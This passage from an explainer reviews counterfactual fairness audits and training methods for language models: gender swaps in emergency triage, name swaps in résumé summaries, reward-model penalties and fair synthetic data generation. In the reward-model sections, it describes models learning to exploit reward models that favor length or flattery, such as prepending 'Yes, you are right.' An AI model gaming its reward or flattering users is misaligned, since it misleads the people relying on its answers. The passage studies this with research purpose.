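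Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and make diversity one of the policy's goals. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a related measure, which compares each group's graduation rate under a college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. Many efficient policies can satisfy it. Both proposals depend on the effects of admission, which a college could in principle study by admitting some applicants at random.

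## Counterfactual tests and training for language models and reward models

In a swap test, a developer runs a language model on two prompts that differ only in a name or a stated attribute and compares the outputs. A university can't run such a test to find out how an applicant would have scored in another group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sahaj Garg and colleagues, who in 2019 swapped words that name groups and penalized a toxicity classifier for any difference between its outputs for a comment and for the swapped copy.

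### What a swap leaves unchanged

Swapping the group in a prompt about a group 1 applicant who scored 65 produces a prompt about a group 0 applicant who scored 65. In the original test-score model, the same applicant would have scored 75 in group 0, so the swap changes A but not the score, which A affects. A language model that ranks applicants by score alone passes every such test, although it isn't counterfactually fair in the basic sense. The test matches path-specific counterfactual fairness when the modeler permits every path through the rest of the record.

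In return, the tester needs no causal model of the applicants. The question of whether a person's race can be changed matters little here, because the tester changes only a word and can compare both outputs.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) also changes the attributes that sex affects. In its example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about job applicants. Sex can affect education, sex and education can affect employment, and all three can affect salary. Changing only sex turns a woman with a bachelor's degree and a salary of $52,000 into a man with the same degree and salary. The fuller counterfactual then changes education, employment given the new education, and salary given both.

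At each step, Okanović and colleagues match people by rank, as in the earlier study of patients on painkillers, so they rely on the same untestable assumption. They also need survey data and a causal graph. An employer who fears that a screening program reacts to names can use flips, which require none of this. But a lender whose model relies on salary cannot use flips to learn how sex affects its decisions through salary.

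### Emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a swap test on emergency triage. They turned records from a Boston hospital into 9,368 vignettes, each with an invented first name, the patient's age and gender, the main complaint, vital signs and medications. They made a copy of 9,346 vignettes with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. The other 22 had no copy because they concerned conditions such as prostate or ovarian complaints, for which a swap would make no sense. Five language models then gave every vignette an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

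The ratio in this table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. For the last column, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both vignettes and made the pronouns neutral.

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Ratio, women to men | Different levels after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
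| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Before the study, the researchers set 5 percent as the most disagreement that chance would produce, and they conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender. But they measured chance variation only for Gemini, by running 500 vignettes twice through a different hosting service. The two outputs differed in 2 of the 499 valid pairs.

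For the other models, the last column suggests that 5 percent was often too low. After the removal, the two vignettes in a pair should be the same text, so any disagreement between them should be randomness in the model. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron disagreed with themselves about as often as they disagreed across genders, or more often. (Removing age could change how random a model is, so the column is only a rough baseline.)

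A flip rate is a poor measure of a small effect in a random model. Suppose that a model rates a patient urgent with probability p if the vignette says "male" and q if it says "female", and that each run is independent. The twins disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a model rates the man urgent with probability p and the woman with probability q, two runs on the same vignette disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the man's version and 2q(1 − q) for the woman's. Runs on the two different versions disagree more often than the average of these two rates, by exactly (p − q)². If p is 60 percent and q is 50 percent, the two versions disagree 50 percent of the time, compared with an average of 49 percent for reruns. The direction of the disagreements is far more informative. Only the man is rated urgent in 30 percent of pairs and only the woman in 20 percent, and the difference is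 p − q.

This is why the evidence against DeepSeek is strong even though its flip rate is no higher than its apparent randomness. The woman got the less urgent level in about 8 percent of pairs and the man in about 4 percent. Randomness alone would split the disagreements evenly, and they did split evenly, with a ratio of 1.00, once the name, age and gender were removed. Among patients with chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini is sensitive to the swap by either measure. Mistral's ratio is compatible with an even split, and Nemotron's shows a slight tilt against men. Neither result is good evidence of a large gender effect.

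Group statistics would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias, because among patients given the same urgency level, the shares of women and men the hospital admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Young and Matthews then changed one detail at a time. With DeepSeek, substituting a name of the same gender and race changed 9.9 percent of levels, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing the gender but keeping the name changed 11.0 percent, with a ratio of 1.57. The gender word therefore accounts for much of the effect. They attribute another part to age, because a ratio of 1.25 remained when they removed the name and gender but kept the age. But they were comparing the stripped vignette with the original, which still states the gender, so gender could also explain that ratio.

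In the same tests on Gemini, each change altered between 18 and 19 percent of levels, more than the full swap did. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the model more consistent. But these tests ran on the other hosting service, which could account for much of the difference.

Reruns would also help in judging remedies. An instruction to ignore demographics raised the flip rate from 12.7 to 34.3 percent for Mistral and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1-Nano. The instruction may have drawn the models' attention to gender, which is the audit's proposed explanation, or it may have made their answers more erratic. GPT-4.1-Nano shows some sign of the attention effect, since the ratio moved to 0.80, which disfavors men.

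### Summaries of résumés

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) paired 1,073 synthetic résumés with real job postings and had four models summarize each applicant under eight names, which signaled four racial groups and two genders. Their design included a rerun of every prompt, for a total of 982,656 summaries. Each summary had to give three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the applicant fitted the job.

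On average, the names made almost no difference. Mean summary length differed between groups by less than one word, and mean sentiment by about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. To look for rarer effects, Nghiem and colleagues scored the fourth sentence for how subjective it was and how much initiative it attributed to the applicant. They called a difference large if it exceeded 95 percent of the differences between two runs with the same name. In the three open-source models, name swaps produced large differences more often than reruns did. In GPT-4o-mini, they did so about as often as reruns.

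Of the groups of summaries in which a name swap caused a large difference, 72 to 88 percent also showed a large difference between reruns with the same name. The swap still had some effect beyond this instability, because names from different racial groups produced large differences more often than names from the same group. Differences in name length had no effect.

The researchers next asked two models to act as recruiters and score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The recruiters read either the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the whole summary. The table gives the share of applicants whose score varied by at least two points across the eight names:

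| What the recruiter read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Recruiters who read the résumés scored some groups consistently higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, these differences vanished or became negligible, but individual scores varied much more. The evaluative sentences would have passed an audit that compared only group averages, despite this variation. They almost never included the candidate's name, so the name could affect the recruiter only through the wording.

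Nghiem and colleagues regard this instability as a violation of counterfactual fairness, but that conclusion is premature for the part that also appears when the same prompt is rerun. Eight sentences written under a single name would also differ, and a recruiter would score them differently. An applicant who loses a job this way has been treated arbitrarily, but not necessarily because of their name. The finding does suggest a simple safeguard, since running the same prompt twice flags roughly three quarters of the cases at risk and doesn't require the employer to know anyone's race or gender.

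### Reward models that favor length or flattery

A developer may want to remove a dependence like this by training. Much of a chat model's behavior comes from a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry,

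P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

where x is the prompt and r is the score. If people tend to choose long answers, or ones that flatter them, the reward model may learn to favor length or flattery for its own sake, and the language model will exploit this.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length or flattery as a nuisance attribute Z and apply the theory of Veitch and colleagues. In their graph, the prompt and answer determine the true quality, which determines the human label. Z affects part of the answer and also affects the label directly, because the people who compare answers are biased. The part of the input that Z does not affect is independent of Z, so an invariant score must be too:

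r(x, y) is independent of Z

To push the model's scores toward independence from Z, the training method sorts answers into bins by Z, such as length, and penalizes the discrepancy between the scores in every pair of bins. The paper acknowledges that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. It also tests a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the preferred and the rejected answers.

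In the flattery test, the user suggested an answer and expressed doubt about it. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80 percent of the training pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the remaining 20 percent. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93 percent of the test prompts. The penalty cut this to 63 percent, and the conditional version to 20 percent.

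The conditional penalty's advantage makes sense because the researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred, so the label influenced Z. In that case, as with the film genres, the unconditional penalty penalizes an already invariant model, here one that judges only correctness. Real flattery may arise differently and require the unconditional penalty. The user's suggestion was also correct in every prompt, so the test covered only a stock phrase and never required the model to contradict the user.

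Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was better on every measure. In one test, the researchers filtered film reviews so that favorable ones were linked to comedy, then trained models to classify them. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias from 20 to 8 but lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy from 76 to 56 percent. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias to 12 and raised that accuracy to 89 percent. In a test of yes-or-no decisions about people described by age, race and gender, the average effect of these attributes was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. In the length test, stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, but the ranking alone is not enough to tell whether they removed a bias toward long answers or replaced it with a bias toward short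 ones.

Scores are also hard to compare across prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of the preferences that the formula predicts, so the training does not fix a common scale. The length bins mix answers to many prompts, so some of the difference between bins may be meaningless.

### Dividing the representation in two

The penalty requires the developer to name Z in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this. They take the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer and encode it as two sets of numbers, one meant to hold what determines human preference and the other everything else. Three parts of the network train together:

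- The reward head predicts the score from the first set only, and a penalty discourages that set from keeping more information than it needs.
- A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both sets, so the encoder can't simply throw information away.
- An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the second set, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

They tested the method by adding a stock opening, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80 percent of preferred and 20 percent of rejected training answers. On test answers with the phrase added at random, an ordinary reward model identified the preferred answer 11.4 percentage points less often than one trained on clean data. With the new method, the drop was 1.7 points. The method also helped in ordinary use. Language models trained with it solved 74.0 percent of math problems similar to the training set, compared with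 67.8 percent for an ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent for the best competing method. On other collections of problems, the figures were 89.6, 83.1 and 88.5 percent, in the same order.

Nothing in the training makes the first set of numbers causal, although Yang and colleagues call it that. The adversary removes from the second set whatever predicts preferences. If people in the training data prefer long answers, length predicts preferences, so the adversary pushes it out of the second set and toward the first, which determines the reward. The method therefore separates features that predict preferences from those that don't, and a shortcut predicts preferences until the data shift. In the experiments, the method relied less on the shortcuts tested, which is valuable, but these results give no reason to expect the same for every shortcut.

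### Invariance in open-ended answers

A score or an urgency level either changes or stays the same. Two essays can differ in every sentence and still give the same advice. Demir and colleagues therefore define invariance on what an answer conveys. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender, and let H(Y) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer Y. They require, for every h,

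P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

This condition is distributional, so it allows for the randomness that complicated the audits. They apply it only where the attribute should not matter. From public datasets they built 2,582 pairs of prompts about men and women or about Black and white people, and they used a language model to sort the pairs under a policy written with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs the answers should match, as with cooking instructions. In 379 the answer should depend on the attribute, as with a request for notable female filmmakers. In the other 466, it is acceptable for the answers either to match or to depend on the attribute.

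No formula computes H, so a reward model's score is used as a substitute. The reward model was itself biased. In 69 percent of comparisons, it gave identical answers a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and in 74 percent, it gave them a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman.

A constant preference of this kind is harmless under GRPO, the training method Demir and colleagues used, because GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the others. But the reward model also scored answers higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. A model can gain this bonus during training by tailoring its answers to the group. They started from a small model first trained only on conversations that mentioned no people. Ordinary training made it more helpful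 but also increased the differences in how it treated the groups.

They compared four remedies. Response Matching penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, which also punishes harmless changes of name or pronoun. Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping the demographic words in it, and averages the results. An answer that scores 10 and 2 then beats one that scores 5 and 5, even though the first suits only one group. Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the gap between the average scores for the two prompts:

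½(μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to x and x′. This runs into the missing common scale. Suppose that the reward model adds one point to everything written for a man. The model could give men and women the same answers and would still incur a penalty, which would push it to give men worse ones.

The fourth remedy removes the extra point by making each comparison under a single prompt. Let τ(y) be the answer y with its demographic words swapped. The penalty becomes

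½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where y and y′ are answers to x and x′. The first term asks whether what the model writes for a man would score as well for a woman, once "he" has become "she", as what it writes for her.

Three other language models judged the results on substance, tone, the level of competence assumed and unprompted remarks about the person's group. Ordinary training ranked last on all four criteria, and the fourth remedy ranked first overall. Scores for general helpfulness were similar. Response Matching did well on tests with fixed choices but poorly on free text. For example, when users asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, a model trained with Response Matching told a white user that race was irrelevant but directed a Black user to Black-led institutions and churches.

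The evidence is limited because each judge saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the swap, and agreement between the judges was only fair after correction for chance. Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal advice, because the reward model can score two different answers equally. Under every remedy, the model became less even-handed than it had been at the start. When the training data also included prompts whose answers should depend on the attribute, the fourth remedy still improved the judges' ratings, but on one test of yes-or-no decisions the gap between groups grew as large as under ordinary training.

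### Generating people fairly

Okanović and colleagues address a different task, in which the language model invents a person. For example, an analyst testing an employment service with invented applicants might give the model each applicant's sex and age and ask it to generate their education, employment and salary. A perfectly realistic model would reproduce the disparities in the population. Forcing averages to be equal across groups would remove those disparities, but it would also remove differences that the analyst wants to keep, such as those that come from education.

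They therefore define fairness as the removal of a chosen set of direct, indirect and spurious effects of the attribute on each generated fact. The analyst can exempt any path that passes through a permitted variable. The method fits a statistical model to survey data, alters that model along the forbidden paths and samples a complete record from it. It then puts the record into the prompt, and the language model turns it into a story. If the story gets a fact wrong, the method prompts the language model again. Because the facts come from the record, the language model's own associations between sex and salary no longer decide them.

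Okanović and colleagues prove that if the analyst removes every effect of sex, the generated records for people of a given age follow the reference group's real distribution at that age, whichever sex the prompt states. If men are the reference group, generated 40-year-old women have the same distribution of education, jobs and salaries as real 40-year-old men. A gap between the sexes can still appear overall if the women in the prompts are older than the men. When the method is run in reverse to predict the sex of a 40-year-old with a certain degree and salary, the prediction depends only on age.

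Assuming the graph is correct, this guarantee does not depend on how one person's outcomes in two worlds are related. An invented applicant has no actual record to match, so the guarantee needs only a distribution, which survey data can identify. The graph itself is untestable, including its assumption that no hidden cause links sex or age to the later facts.

The researchers tested the method with four language models on three American surveys and one simulated population. When they removed all the effects, the 95 percent interval for the remaining gap between the groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed sex to affect salary through education, a larger gap remained, as intended. One of the four models, Qwen3.8-27B, made these measurements by extracting the facts from every story, including its own. The measurements would not detect a story that gave a woman the right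 salary but described her in stereotyped terms.
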